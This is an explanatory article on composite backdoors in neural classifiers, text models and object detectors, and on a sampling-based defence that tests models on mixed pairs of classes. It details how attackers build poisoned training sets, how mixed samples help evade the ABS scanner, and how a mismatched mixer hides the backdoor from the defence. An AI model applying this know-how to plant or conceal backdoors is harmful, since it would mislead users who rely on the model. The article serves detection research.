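# Detecting composite backdoors by testing a model on combinations of classes: how it works and where it fails

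## What a composite backdoor is and how it is planted

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, it outputs an answer the attacker chose. In a composite backdoor, the trigger is a combination of features from two or more of the model's own classes. For example, a face-recognition system with this backdoor would identify person A and person B correctly in separate photographs but output person C for a photograph of them together. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack and sketched a defence, which is to test the suspect model on many combinations of classes and look for a pair that keeps producing an unrelated third class. How well this defence can work depends on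 what the attacker plants.

### Classifiers, class scores and patch triggers

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The running example here uses CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 very small colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, among them airplane, automobile and bird. A neural network for this task works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the image x into a list of numbers f(x), the features. The last layer then computes one score for each class, the logit. In the notation of Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, the logit of class i is

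zᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

where the weights wᵢ and the bias bᵢ are numbers that come out of training. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest one. An image can therefore score highly for two classes at once, although the user sees only one label.

The simplest backdoors use a fixed patch as the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one of the earliest, in a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied a random portion of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. In one version the false label was always the next digit up, and the network mislabelled more than 99% of the images that carried the trigger. Its average error on clean images was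 slightly lower than that of a network trained only on clean images. The same method worked on traffic signs, where a sticker the size of a Post-it note made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

Percentages of this kind are attack success rates, meaning the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target label, the class the attacker chose. A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, pairs this measure with clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. An attacker needs both to be high. A customer who has outsourced the training will normally test the model on held-out images and reject it if it does badly. Since those images are all clean, Gu and colleagues concluded that validation testing alone cannot detect the attack.

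Yu and colleagues give a compact account of what a patch does inside the network. They write the features of a triggered image as f(x) + δ, the features of the clean image plus a shift δ that the trigger causes. For the backdoor to fire, the target label t must beat every other class j by some margin Δ:

(wₜ − wⱼ) · f(x) + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) ≥ Δ

On an ordinary image of class j the first term is negative, because the image looks like class j. The shift and the biases have to outweigh it on almost any image that carries the patch. Lin and colleagues regard this as the weak point of patch attacks, because training turns the patch into an exceptionally strong feature of the target label, and a scanner that looks for such features can find it. Patches are also rigid. A backdoor trained with one frontal photograph of a person as its patch may not fire on the same person in profile.

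### A trigger made of two ordinary classes

The composite attack uses a combination of existing classes as its trigger, without adding a new feature. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Lin and colleagues, the model outputs bird (the target label) for an image that combines any airplane with any automobile (the trigger labels). *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on detection, uses a face-recognition model to illustrate how this differs from a patch trigger. The picture that activates the backdoor shows the same two people as the picture used in training, but they look different in it.

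Each part of the trigger must leave the model's behaviour unchanged when it appears alone. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) states this condition for a related attack, in which a hat and a bow tie together activate the backdoor but a face with only one of them gets its correct label. In a composite backdoor, unlike in that attack, the parts are themselves classes the model is trained to recognise, such as airplanes and automobiles. The model must still label each of them correctly, or its clean accuracy will drop and reveal the attack.

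Lin and colleagues note that when an image shows features of several classes, a model gives all of those classes a large logit, even if each of its training images showed only one class. For example, a clean CIFAR-10 model shown half an airplane joined to half an automobile gives both classes a large logit before softmax reduces the result to a single label. Because the model already detects both classes, the attacker only has to change which label it outputs when those two logits are high together.

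Each class can be pictured as a region of feature space. Images that combine an airplane and an automobile fall between the airplane and automobile regions. In a clean model, the boundary between the two classes runs through this area, so the model classifies a combined image as one or the other. Poisoned training makes the model classify images in this area as birds.

A composite backdoor can leave the classification of ordinary images unchanged, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an airplane picture gets logits of 10 for airplane, 2 for automobile and 1 for bird, and an automobile picture gets 2, 10 and 1. Suppose also that the features of a combined picture lie exactly midway between those of its two sources. Because the last layer is linear, the combined picture's logits are also midway, at 6, 6 and 1. If training then raises the bird logit to 7 on both airplane and automobile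 pictures, the model still classifies each of them correctly, by 10 to 7. But the combined picture now gets 6, 6 and 7, so the model classifies it as a bird.

Real networks are not quite as simple as this sketch, as an experiment by Lin and colleagues shows. They took a clean CIFAR-10 model and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data, which left the features unchanged. The attack success rate reached 22.5%. Retraining the last three trainable layers raised it to 62.8%, and retraining the last five raised it to 77.0%, close to the 80.8% of a model trained from scratch. Redrawing the boundaries in the last layer therefore accounts for a little of the attack's success, and most of it seems to come from rearranging the features.

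A related experiment on face verification supports the same conclusion. In face verification, a network maps each face to a list of numbers, and two photographs count as the same person if their lists are close. After poisoned training, the lists for the two trigger people were substantially farther apart, with the target person's lists between them. The lists for photographs containing both trigger people had moved close to the target's.

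Lin and colleagues compare the planted rule to an XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. That fits the labels airplane and automobile, which survive when one of the two objects is present and give way when both are. From the side of the target label the rule is a plain AND: bird comes out if there is an airplane and an automobile. (Pictures of actual birds still come out as bird too.)

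### The three kinds of training data

The attacker in this scenario knows the network in full and can use its training set, for instance because a customer has outsourced the training or because the model was trained on public data. When Lin and colleagues tried to do without the training set by reconstructing typical images from the model, the resulting backdoors worked poorly. They attribute this to the reconstructed images being too similar, which meant the network was trained on too few of the ways the two classes can combine.

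With real training images the attacker needs one more tool, a mixer, which is a procedure that combines two inputs into one. For CIFAR-10 the mixer cuts each of two images in half and stitches one half of each together. The attacker then assembles a training set from three sources:

- Normal samples are ordinary images with their correct labels.
- Poisonous samples combine an image of one trigger label with an image of the other, and carry the target label. Here that means an airplane joined to an automobile, with the label bird.
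- Mixed samples combine two images of the same class and carry that class's correct label, for example two halves of different cats with the label cat. The attacker makes them for all ten classes.

A poisonous sample is the pair (mixer(x_A, x_B), C), where A and B are the trigger labels and C is the target label. A mixed sample is the pair (mixer(x_K, x′_K), K), where K is any class. The main CIFAR-10 model used 25,000 normal, 25,000 mixed and 5,000 poisonous samples. Lin and colleagues set the share of poisonous samples roughly in inverse proportion to the number of classes, so a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes needed only 467 among about 600,000 training images (0.08%).

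Training is mostly standard. For tasks that use a mixer, the procedure draws and mixes new samples in every pass through the data, so the network trains on many different airplane-automobile pairs and cannot memorise a few. The loss function, the quantity that training reduces, is the usual classification loss plus a second term for the two trigger labels and the target label. This term pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels, which makes training more stable.

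The mixed samples are there to keep the network from learning the seam between two half-images as a sign of a bird, not to teach it about airplanes combined with automobiles. Stitching the halves together leaves a straight line where the pixel values change abruptly, and without mixed samples every training image with such a line has the label bird. The line is far easier to learn than the combination of two objects. When Lin and colleagues left the mixed samples out, the attack success rate rose to 98.4%, but the network had learned the seam as a feature of birds, so they had accidentally planted a patch backdoor. A backdoor scanner called ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) reconstructed a straight-line trigger that flipped the network's predictions on all of the scanner's test images.

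Mixed samples put the same seam into pictures of every class, so the seam carries no information about the label. Adding them lowered the attack's success rate from 98.4% to 80.8%, and the best trigger that ABS could reconstruct changed the model's prediction on 22% of images, compared with 24% for a clean model. The drop in success rate is probably a fair measure of how much harder the real combination is to learn than the seam. Normal samples are also necessary. A model trained only on mixed and poisonous samples was four percentage points less accurate on clean data than the clean model, and ABS detected it, apparently because the network treated the seams as a kind of image filter.

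Mixed samples always join two images of one class, and poisonous samples always join images from the two trigger labels. No training image joins any other pair of different classes, such as a cat and a truck. Training therefore does not determine what the model will output for nearly all pairs of different classes, and the sampling defence relies on images of those pairs.

### Two attack modes and seven tasks

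An attacker can use the backdoor in two ways. In the trigger-only mode, the input contains the trigger and nothing else important. For example, the model classifies a photograph of persons A and B as person C. This mode makes little sense for a patch trigger, because nobody would submit a sticker on its own to a face-recognition system. In the trigger+other mode, the attacker adds the whole combination to a picture of something else. For example, if person K stands in front and A and B appear in the background, the model outputs C instead of K.

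Lin and colleagues tested the attack on four classification tasks and three object detection tasks, in which the model finds and labels every object in a picture. The object detection figures below are mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many objects the model finds with how many of its labels are right. The two columns on the right show success in each mode.

| Task and dataset | Clean model, ordinary inputs | Backdoored model, ordinary inputs | Trigger only | Trigger+other |
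|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | not tested |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | not tested |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| News topics (AG's News) | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Object detection (COCO) | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.721 | not applicable |
| Object detection (VOC) | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.678 | not applicable |
| Object detection (ILSVRC) | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.536 | not applicable |

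The paper summarises these results as an average accuracy loss of 0.5% and an average success of 76.5%. The second figure averages four success rates with three precision scores, which measure something different. The four classification tasks alone average 85.5%, which is more useful for a reader interested in classifiers and still clearly below the 99% that a patch can reach. In these tasks, a composite backdoor fails on about one triggered input in seven, and on CIFAR-10 it fails on almost one in five.

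The trigger+other mode is about five points less effective than the trigger-only mode in both tasks where Lin and colleagues could compare them. They attribute the drop to the additional subject's features weakening those of the trigger. CIFAR-10 images are too small to hold a third object, so the running example exists only in the trigger-only mode.

The attacker needs the mixer only during training. Lin and colleagues edited a few face pictures by hand so that the trigger people appeared more naturally, and the backdoor fired on eight of nine pictures in the trigger-only mode and seven of nine in the trigger+other mode. Nine pictures is a very small sample, and the object-detection results are better evidence because the test inputs were unedited photographs in which the objects really occurred together. In those tasks, though, the trigger usually also required a certain arrangement, such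 as a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack also extends to combinations of three or four classes.

### What the defender has to work with

Defenders usually look for a backdoor after the model has been trained. In what Yu and colleagues call the post-training scenario, someone has downloaded or bought a finished model and has to decide whether to trust it without seeing its training data. This rules out methods that filter poisoned samples from the training set. Papers differ on what else the defender has. Yu and colleagues assume only the weights of the last layer and no data. Liu and colleagues assume a small set of clean samples that covers every class, and *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* assumes a clean validation set but no image that contains the trigger.

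The sampling defence needs some clean data. Lin and colleagues give the defender a small test set. They also assume the defender knows the attacker's mixer, which is a much stronger assumption. The method uses only the model's output labels, so the defender does not need to look inside the network.

Ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model is 0.3 points less accurate than its clean counterpart, but a defender who has only the one model cannot make that comparison. Each clean test image shows a single object, so the tests never include an airplane together with an automobile. However, the trigger of a composite backdoor is made of classes on the model's own list, so a defender with a few clean images of each class already has all of its parts. This is an advantage over defending against a patch, which could be any pattern of pixels and which clean images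 give no hint of.

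## How the sampling defence works, from mixed inputs to a verdict

A composite trigger consists of the model's own classes, so repeatedly mixing clean images of random classes will eventually produce it by chance. The defence that Lin and colleagues sketch at the end of their paper mixes images this way on a large scale and looks for the trigger's pattern in the results. They call the defence preliminary, describe it briefly and test it only on CIFAR-10.

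### From random pairs to a chart for each class

The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw two clean images at random. They may come from any two classes, or from the same class.
2. Combine them with the attacker's mixer or something close to it (the next section deals with this requirement).
3. Give the combined image (a probe) to the model and record the predicted label.
4. Repeat this many times. For each class, collect all the probes that contain it and work out what share of them received each label. These shares are the class's Global Prediction Frequency, or GPF.
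5. Look for two classes whose mixtures both tend to produce the same third class. Each such case is a candidate rule, for example "airplane and automobile together give bird".
6. Compute a score for each candidate rule, the rule intensity, and compare it with a threshold.

The GPF of airplane can be drawn as a bar chart with ten bars, one for each label the model can output. The airplane bar is normally the tallest, because every probe in this chart contains part of an airplane. The other nine bars come mostly from the partners. For example, given half an airplane and half a cat, the model sometimes outputs cat. A composite backdoor raises the bird bar by making the model output bird for pictures that contain no bird.

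Lin and colleagues do not say how many probes the defender should use. Forty images per class are enough to pair an airplane with an automobile in 1,600 ways, and cutting the images differently gives more mixtures. But those 1,600 pairings contain only 80 distinct images, so they are less informative than the same number of mixtures made without reusing images.

The method uses only predicted labels, so the defender could test a model that runs on someone else's server and returns one label for each image. *AEVA* (2021), a paper on a different detector, assumes this situation, with a defender who has 40 validation images per class and gets only the final label for each query. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also use only predicted labels in *Model X-ray*, and point out that many detectors need the model's weights or logits.

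Working with labels alone loses some information. In the previous section's invented example, the backdoor raised the bird logit of a combined picture from 1 to 7, just above the 6 of airplane and automobile. If it had risen only to 5, the label would have been airplane or automobile, and a defender who saw only labels would have noticed nothing, while one with the logits would have seen a high bird score in a picture without a bird.

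### A worked example with ten classes

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how a backdoor changes the charts. The CIFAR-10 classes are numbered from 0 to 9, with airplane as class 0, automobile as class 1 and bird as class 2. Suppose each airplane image's partner comes from any of the ten classes with equal probability, including airplane. Suppose also a clean model always outputs one of the two classes in the picture and picks each half the time.

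In the airplane chart of this clean model, each foreign class (any class other than airplane) has a frequency of 0.05. Cat, for example, is the partner in one in ten probes, and the model outputs cat for half of those. Airplane gets the remaining 0.55.

Now add a backdoor with the 80.8% success rate of the main CIFAR-10 model, and assume that it affects only mixtures of an airplane and an automobile. When it fails, the model again splits evenly between the two classes. One airplane probe in ten has an automobile as partner, so the frequency of bird in the airplane chart becomes

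0.05 + 0.1 × 0.808 = 0.1308

or about 0.13. Automobile now wins only 9.6% of the mixtures in which it is the partner (half of the 19.2% on which the backdoor fails), and its frequency drops from 0.05 to 0.1 × 0.096 = 0.0096, or about 0.01. Airplane loses the same amount and falls to 0.51.

| Predicted label | Airplane chart, clean model | Airplane chart, backdoored model | Automobile chart, backdoored model |
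|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Automobile | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Bird | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The automobile chart has the same excess of bird, because every mixture of an airplane and an automobile counts in both charts. The charts of the other eight classes do not change.

The excess in the airplane chart shows that some airplane mixtures are labelled bird too often, but not which other class is responsible. If a single class is responsible, the same probes must produce an equally large excess in that class's own chart. Automobile is the only other class with such an excess, so the two charts together suggest that the trigger is the combination of airplane and automobile. The missing labels support this, since the airplane chart has almost no automobile labels and the automobile chart has almost no airplane labels.

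Real models will not split their answers so evenly. In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023) studied mixtures made by averaging two inputs. They prove that any two separate classes contain inputs whose mixture belongs to neither class. Such a mixture may belong to a third class or to none. They also derive a lower bound on how often a mixture's true label differs from the one its two sources suggest. The bound grows with the distance between the classes and is highest for an even mix. The CIFAR-10 probes join two halves instead of averaging two images, so the result does not carry over directly, but it makes some third-class answers likely in the charts of clean models too.

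### From the charts to a rule intensity

Lin and colleagues read their charts by ranking the output classes by frequency. In their backdoored model, mixtures that contain class 0 most often come out as 0, and next most often as 2, so they say that class 0 induces class 2. Class 1 also induces class 2. They combine these findings into the rule that 0 and 1 together induce 2, and report that the charts support this rule much more strongly than any they could derive from the clean model.

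Reading the charts this way will nearly always produce a rule, even for a clean model. Barring ties, every chart has a second-tallest bar, so every class induces another class. If each class's second-tallest bar were an independent random choice among the other nine, at least two of the ten classes would share one in more than 99.9% of clean models. Finding a candidate rule is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, and the defence has to use rule intensity to separate planted rules from accidental ones.

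The paper specifies only the outline of that score. The defender takes the candidate target label and its inducers from the GPFs, calculates the differences between their frequencies, normalises these differences and adds them up. Several choices remain open:

- Which frequencies to subtract. In the airplane chart, the difference could be between bird and airplane, between bird and automobile, or between bird and a typical foreign class.
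- What to divide by when normalising.
- How to get from the scores of many candidate rules to one score for the model. Taking the highest would be natural.
- Where to put the threshold. The text gives no number.

In the worked example, all three versions of the difference increase when the backdoor is present. Bird minus airplane goes from −0.50 to −0.38, bird minus automobile from 0 to 0.12, and bird minus a typical foreign class from 0 to 0.08. The choice of version may therefore not matter much for a strong backdoor, but a threshold chosen for one version can't be reused for another.

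Lin and colleagues published code for their attack, and *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), another detection paper, used it to rebuild the airplane-automobile backdoor. The following formula for the rule intensity, however, is a reconstruction from the wording of the original paper, and the authors' own calculation may differ. Let G(c | a) be the frequency of label c in the chart of class a, and let m(a) be the median frequency of the foreign classes in that chart. The intensity of the rule "a and b together induce c" is then

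R(a, b → c) = [G(c | a) − m(a)] / m(a) + [G(c | b) − m(b)] / m(b)

Each term is the amount by which c's frequency exceeds that of a typical foreign class, divided by the typical class's frequency. The model's score is the highest R among its candidate rules. For the clean model in the example, every R is zero. For the backdoored model, each of the two charts contributes (0.1308 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 1.62, so R for the bird rule is about 3.2.

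Under the example's assumptions, R is four times the attack success rate, regardless of the number of classes, because adding classes shrinks both the trigger pair's share of each chart and the share of every foreign class. However, a defender needs more probes to measure these smaller frequencies.

With this formula, as with any that adds the two contributions, a very large excess in one chart can compensate for a negligible one in the other. But a rule that requires both classes should score high only if both charts show a clear excess. Using the smaller of the two terms instead of their sum would enforce this.

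The contrast with Su and colleagues shows what a complete specification looks like. Their method also counts the labels that a model assigns to combinations of clean images. They take three images, lay a flat plane through them in the space of all possible images, extend it well beyond the three, and query the model at a grid of points. The frequency of label m is the share of the plane that receives it, pₘ = A(m) / A(plane), where A stands for area. They then reduce these frequencies to a single number, the Rényi entropy

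H = 1 / (1 − α) × log(Σ pₘ^α), with α = 10

which is low when one label covers most of the plane. They observed that the target label does spread in this way around clean images in backdoored models, and they explain it by a shortcut from ordinary images to the target. The seven attacks in their main evaluation do not include a composite one. Their score also does not record which classes led to the dominant label, whereas the GPF keeps a separate chart for each class in order to name the trigger.

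### What the original tests found

Lin and colleagues first applied the defence to four clean and six backdoored CIFAR-10 models. With a matching mixer, they found a threshold that separated all the clean models from all the backdoored ones, though ten models is a small sample for estimating an error rate.

In a second test, the defender had the full validation set, which for CIFAR-10 is the 10,000 images not used in training. The defence detected all six backdoored models from the experiments on training methods. The paper does not give the verdict on the clean baseline model from those experiments, so this test does not show whether the defence raises false alarms.

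The attack's success rate varies widely across the six models, which makes the result more informative than six copies of one backdoor would be. The table lists the measured success rates. The two columns on the right give the values that the worked example and the reconstructed formula would predict at each rate.

| How the attacker trained the model | Attack success rate (measured) | Bird in the airplane chart (predicted) | Rule intensity (predicted) |
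|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, with all three kinds of data | 80.8% | 0.131 | 3.2 |
| From scratch, without normal samples | 79.9% | 0.130 | 3.2 |
| From scratch, without mixed samples | 98.4% | does not apply | does not apply |
| Retraining the last five layers | 77.0% | 0.127 | 3.1 |
| Retraining the last three layers | 62.8% | 0.113 | 2.5 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 22.5% | 0.073 | 0.9 |

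The last model is the most interesting one detected. Its backdoor fires on fewer than one triggered image in four, and retraining lowered its clean accuracy to 1.8 percentage points below the clean model's, so an attacker would have little reason to use it. It is also the hardest of the six to detect. In the idealised charts, bird rises only from 0.05 to 0.073, an excess that ordinary differences between classes could easily hide. The paper does not report how far this model was above the threshold, which would be a better measure of the method's sensitivity than the verdict.

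The predictions do not apply to the model trained without mixed samples, because its real trigger was the seam. Every probe has a seam, so this model probably outputs bird for most mixtures, whatever classes they contain, and bird would be prominent in every chart. A defender would be right to reject the model, but the charts would not distinguish airplane and automobile from the other classes. The defender would be rejecting it because of a patch-like backdoor that the mixer happened to activate.

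### Averaged charts against a table of every pair

A GPF chart combines the results for all ten partners of a class, and this loses information that the defender already had. Let P(c | a, b) be the share of mixtures of class a with class b that the model labels c. The chart of class a is the average of these shares over all partners:

G(c | a) = (1/10) × [P(c | a, 0) + P(c | a, 1) + … + P(c | a, 9)]

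Ten classes form 45 pairs of different classes. With ten possible labels for each pair, the full table has 450 entries, not counting mixtures within one class, while the charts have only 100. Many different tables produce nearly the same charts, and in some of those tables airplane and automobile have no joint effect.

Three invented models illustrate the problem, all under the even-split assumption. The first has the planted rule from the worked example. The second has two separate weaknesses. Mixtures of an airplane and a ship come out as bird 80.8% of the time, and so do mixtures of an automobile and a truck, but mixtures of an airplane and an automobile never do. In the third model, half an airplane looks slightly like a bird. Any mixture of an airplane or an automobile with another class (apart from bird) comes out as bird 10% of the time, including mixtures of the two.

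| Invented model | Bird in the airplane chart | Bird in the automobile chart | Reconstructed rule intensity | Airplane-automobile mixtures labelled bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted joint rule | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.2 | 81% |
| Two separate pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.2 | 0% |
| Two general tendencies | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.8 | 10% |

In all three models, bird is the second-tallest bar in both charts, so a defender who followed the procedure would derive the same rule each time, but only the first model has that rule. The third model gets the highest score because its small losses are spread over all the partners, which lowers the median that the formula compares bird with. The last column, P(bird | airplane, automobile), is a single entry of the pair table and is enough to distinguish the three models.

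The charts do contain some clues that the ranking doesn't use. In the second model, ship and truck also have an excess of bird, so six candidate pairs have equal scores. It would help the defender distinguish between them that ship is almost absent from the airplane chart and truck from the automobile chart. In the third model, no label is almost absent, and the defender could conclude that no single partner is responsible. But the defender would be using these clues to infer a number that the probes measured directly.

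Averaging causes a further difficulty even when every output is one of the two classes in the picture, because some classes may be easier to recognise from half an image than others. Suppose a clean model outputs truck for 70% of the mixtures of a truck with any other class, and splits its outputs evenly between the two classes for all other mixtures. Truck then has a frequency of 0.07 in the chart of every other class, while the remaining foreign classes have 0.05. This makes truck the second-tallest bar in each of those charts, so any two other classes seem to induce truck, with a reconstructed intensity of 0.8. The backdoor with a success rate of 22.5% scores 0.9, so the averaged charts can barely distinguish a harmless bias towards truck from a weak backdoor.

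A preference of this kind can raise truck's frequency in another class's chart to at most 0.10, because truck is the partner in a tenth of the probes. The frequency can exceed that limit only if the model also outputs truck for pictures without one. The 0.13 for bird in the worked example is above the limit. In these idealised charts, a backdoor has to succeed at least half the time to reach 0.10, and the weakest of the six tested models would stay well below that.

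The pair table avoids this problem because the defender looks only at third classes, which are labels that belong to neither of the two images. If a mixture contains a truck, for example, the defender ignores a truck output. Every third-class entry is zero for an ideal clean model. In a backdoored model's table, the entry for the trigger pair and the target label directly estimates the attack success rate on mixtures of this kind.

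Keeping the table requires no extra queries for a given set of probes, because the defender already knows each probe's two source classes, but it divides the probes among more entries. With 10,000 random probes, each of the ten charts contains about 2,000 results (counting a mixture of two airplanes twice), while each pair of different classes gets only about 200. For ten classes, the table still makes weak backdoors easier to find, despite the smaller samples.

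With the backdoor that has a 22.5% success rate, about 45 of the 200 airplane-automobile probes come out as bird, while a clean model that splits its outputs evenly between the two classes would produce none. In the airplane chart, those 45 are added to about 100 bird outputs from mixtures that really contain a bird, and that 100 varies by about 10 in either direction by chance. The signal is still visible in the chart, but it is less clear than in the pair table, which leaves out those ordinary bird outputs. With many more classes, there are so many pairs that the time needed to fill the table becomes a problem.

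For each of the 45 pairs in a pair table, the defender can simply find the most frequent third class and flag the model if that class's share exceeds a threshold. A more careful version would check whether the effect depends on the two classes together. From P(bird | airplane, automobile), the defender subtracts the usual share of bird when airplane is paired with another class, or the corresponding share for automobile if that is higher. The planted rule in the first invented model keeps its full 81%, and the 10% in the third model drops to zero.

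The pair table would also handle a backdoor that spreads to similar classes better. Poisoned training doesn't specify what the model should output for an airplane joined to a truck, so a network could easily treat the truck like an automobile. If 40% of airplane-truck mixtures also came out as bird, the bird bar in the truck chart would rise to 0.09, and truck would look like a third trigger label. The pair table would show 81% for airplane with automobile, 40% for airplane with truck, and nothing for automobile with truck. A defender could work out from this pattern which pair the attacker probably chose and which is a side effect.

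## How the choice of mixing method decides what is found

A table of every pair makes better use of the probes than averaged charts do, but neither can show a backdoor that no probe activates. A defender may join airplanes to automobiles hundreds of times, but if the joined pictures differ too much from those in the attacker's training set, the model will output airplane or automobile, as a clean model would.

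In the worked example from the previous section, the signal fades quickly as fewer of the defender's probes resemble the attacker's combinations. Let r be the share of airplane-automobile probes that resemble them closely enough that the backdoor can fire. If the backdoor succeeds on 80.8% of those and never fires on the rest, the pair table shows bird for 0.808r of the airplane-automobile probes, and the reconstructed rule intensity is 4 × 0.808r, or about 3.2r. At r = 0.25 the score is only 0.8, the same score that the harmless bias towards trucks produced in a clean model.

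### The test with the wrong mixer

Lin and colleagues ran their defence on CIFAR-10 with two mixers. The first, cruciform-half-crop, matched the attacker's, and the second was diagonal-half-crop. The names suggest that the first cuts each image along its vertical or horizontal midline and the second cuts from corner to corner. Rule intensities were high with the matching mixer and low with the diagonal one. Lin and colleagues conclude that the defender needs to know the mixer's configuration, especially for low-resolution or complex datasets.

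The two kinds of probe are more alike than this result suggests. An airplane picture and an automobile picture can be joined along the vertical midline, with the airplane on the left, or along a diagonal, with the airplane at the lower left. The two joined pictures are identical in three quarters of their pixels. Changing the remaining quarter and the direction of the seam was apparently enough to hide the backdoor from the defence.

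The experiment does not isolate the reason. The missing quarter may contain parts of the objects that the backdoor depends on. The seam may also matter, because the attacker's mixed samples trained the model to disregard straight seams but included no diagonal ones. The backdoor may even have still fired fairly often. Rule intensity measures how far bird stands out from other answers, so it would also fall if diagonal mixtures produced more wrong answers of every sort. The attack success rate on diagonally joined airplanes and automobiles would show how often the backdoor fired, but the paper does not report it. If that rate were high, a pair table might reveal the backdoor even with the wrong mixer.

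### What each mixer keeps and loses

Lin and colleagues designed three mixers for three kinds of data. CIFAR-10 objects fill almost the whole picture, so the half-image mixer keeps a large part of each object. Because it chooses the split at random, any important part of an object appears in at least some of the mixtures, but a single mixture can still leave out the airplane's wings or the automobile's wheels.

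The face photographs are larger, and each comes with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the face is. The crop-and-paste mixer cuts out one face along its box and pastes it into the other photograph without covering too much of the other face. It can also flip the images and vary the size and position of the pasted face.

For news articles, the text mixer splits each text at its punctuation marks and replaces the second half of one article with the second half of another. Each piece stays grammatical, although the topic changes abruptly.

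| Mixer | What a probe keeps | What it loses | What it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-image | Half of each picture, at its original size | The other half of each object | Two complete objects in one picture |
| Crop-and-paste | Both faces, nearly complete | The background of one photograph and part of the other's | Objects that overlap heavily |
| Text | Whole clauses from both articles | About half of each article | Two topics within one clause |

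An attacker can also vary the settings of a mixer. Lin and colleagues trained three backdoored news models using mixers that cut the articles into at most two, three or four pieces and alternated between them. The attack worked with all three settings, with success rates of 89.2%, 86.8% and 86.7% respectively, so a defender has more possibilities to consider. The experiment does not show whether two-piece probes would expose a backdoor trained on four-piece mixtures.

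### Evidence that the backdoor fires on other combinations

Several of Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the backdoor often responds to more than the attacker's exact mixtures. If it didn't, it would be of little use outside a computer file. In face recognition, they tested 1,000 inputs with different size ratios between the two faces and with the second face in each of the eight zones around the centre of the picture. The success rate was largely stable. Most of the face pictures they edited by hand, without the mixer, also set off the backdoor, as did a few news items they wrote with natural transitions such as "by the way".

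Lin and colleagues' tests of object detectors on unedited photographs give better evidence. A detector that learned its backdoor from images made with a mixer scored 0.727 on these photographs, compared with 0.769 for one trained on natural combinations. The backdoor carried over from artificial mixtures to real scenes with only a small loss, so a defender whose probes differ from the attacker's mixtures might still activate it.

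These results are compatible with the failure on CIFAR-10 because the attacker's training data differed. The face mixer varied size and position during training, so the test of sizes and positions covered the kind of variation the model had already seen. The hand-edited pictures went beyond that variation, but there were very few of them. The CIFAR-10 mixer probably varied little except which halves it joined.

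Resolution also matters, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, and cutting it in half removes half of an object that was already hard to make out. The face images have 49 times as many pixels (224 by 224), and the mixer keeps both faces nearly complete. Moving a complete face leaves its features intact, while cutting an airplane in a different place changes which features remain.

The way Lin and colleagues trained the two models may add to the difference. In the face model, they retrained only the final, fully connected layers. The earlier layers, which extract features from the picture, presumably already recognised a person at various sizes and positions, and the backdoor could build on that. The main CIFAR-10 model learned all its layers from the poisoned data, so its features could adapt to one way of cutting. This explanation is a guess. Lin and colleagues could not complete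 the defence on the face model because it required too much computation, so they had no result for a mismatched mixer there.

An attacker who wants to trigger a backdoor with ordinary photographs has to make it respond to many arrangements, which also makes it easier to find with an imperfect mixer. An attacker who can edit the input file may not need such a broad backdoor, because they can make the final input with the same private mixer they used in training. The backdoor can then be limited to the kind of mixtures that mixer produces.

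### Position can be part of the trigger

In object detection, an attacker can combine a narrow trigger with natural photographs by requiring the objects to stand in a certain relation. One of Lin and colleagues' backdoored detectors reports a traffic light when a person holds an umbrella overhead. They selected the poisonous images by comparing the bounding boxes of the two objects, with four conditions:

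- The centre of the umbrella is above the top of the person's box.
- The centre of the person lies between the left and right edges of the umbrella.
- The overlap is greater than 0.07, where overlap means the area that both boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
- The person's box has between 0.6 and 2.4 times the area of the umbrella's.

The last condition is meant to ensure that the two are at similar distances from the camera. Without it, a person in the foreground could line up by chance with an umbrella far behind them.

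Lin and colleagues show a photograph of a person beside an umbrella that does not set off the backdoor, although it contains both trigger classes. The model learned not to respond to such images because training photographs with people and umbrellas in non-trigger positions kept their correct labels and served as counterexamples. In the CIFAR-10 attack, by contrast, every training image that joined an airplane to an automobile was labeled bird, so the model was not trained to ignore a diagonal mixture, even if it happened to do so.

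The same everyday description can also stand for different rules. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor triggered by a person under an umbrella. They changed only the labels of existing photographs, relabelling the person as a stop sign. Their rule requires the top of the person's box to lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box to lie within the umbrella's width. It sets no minimum overlap.

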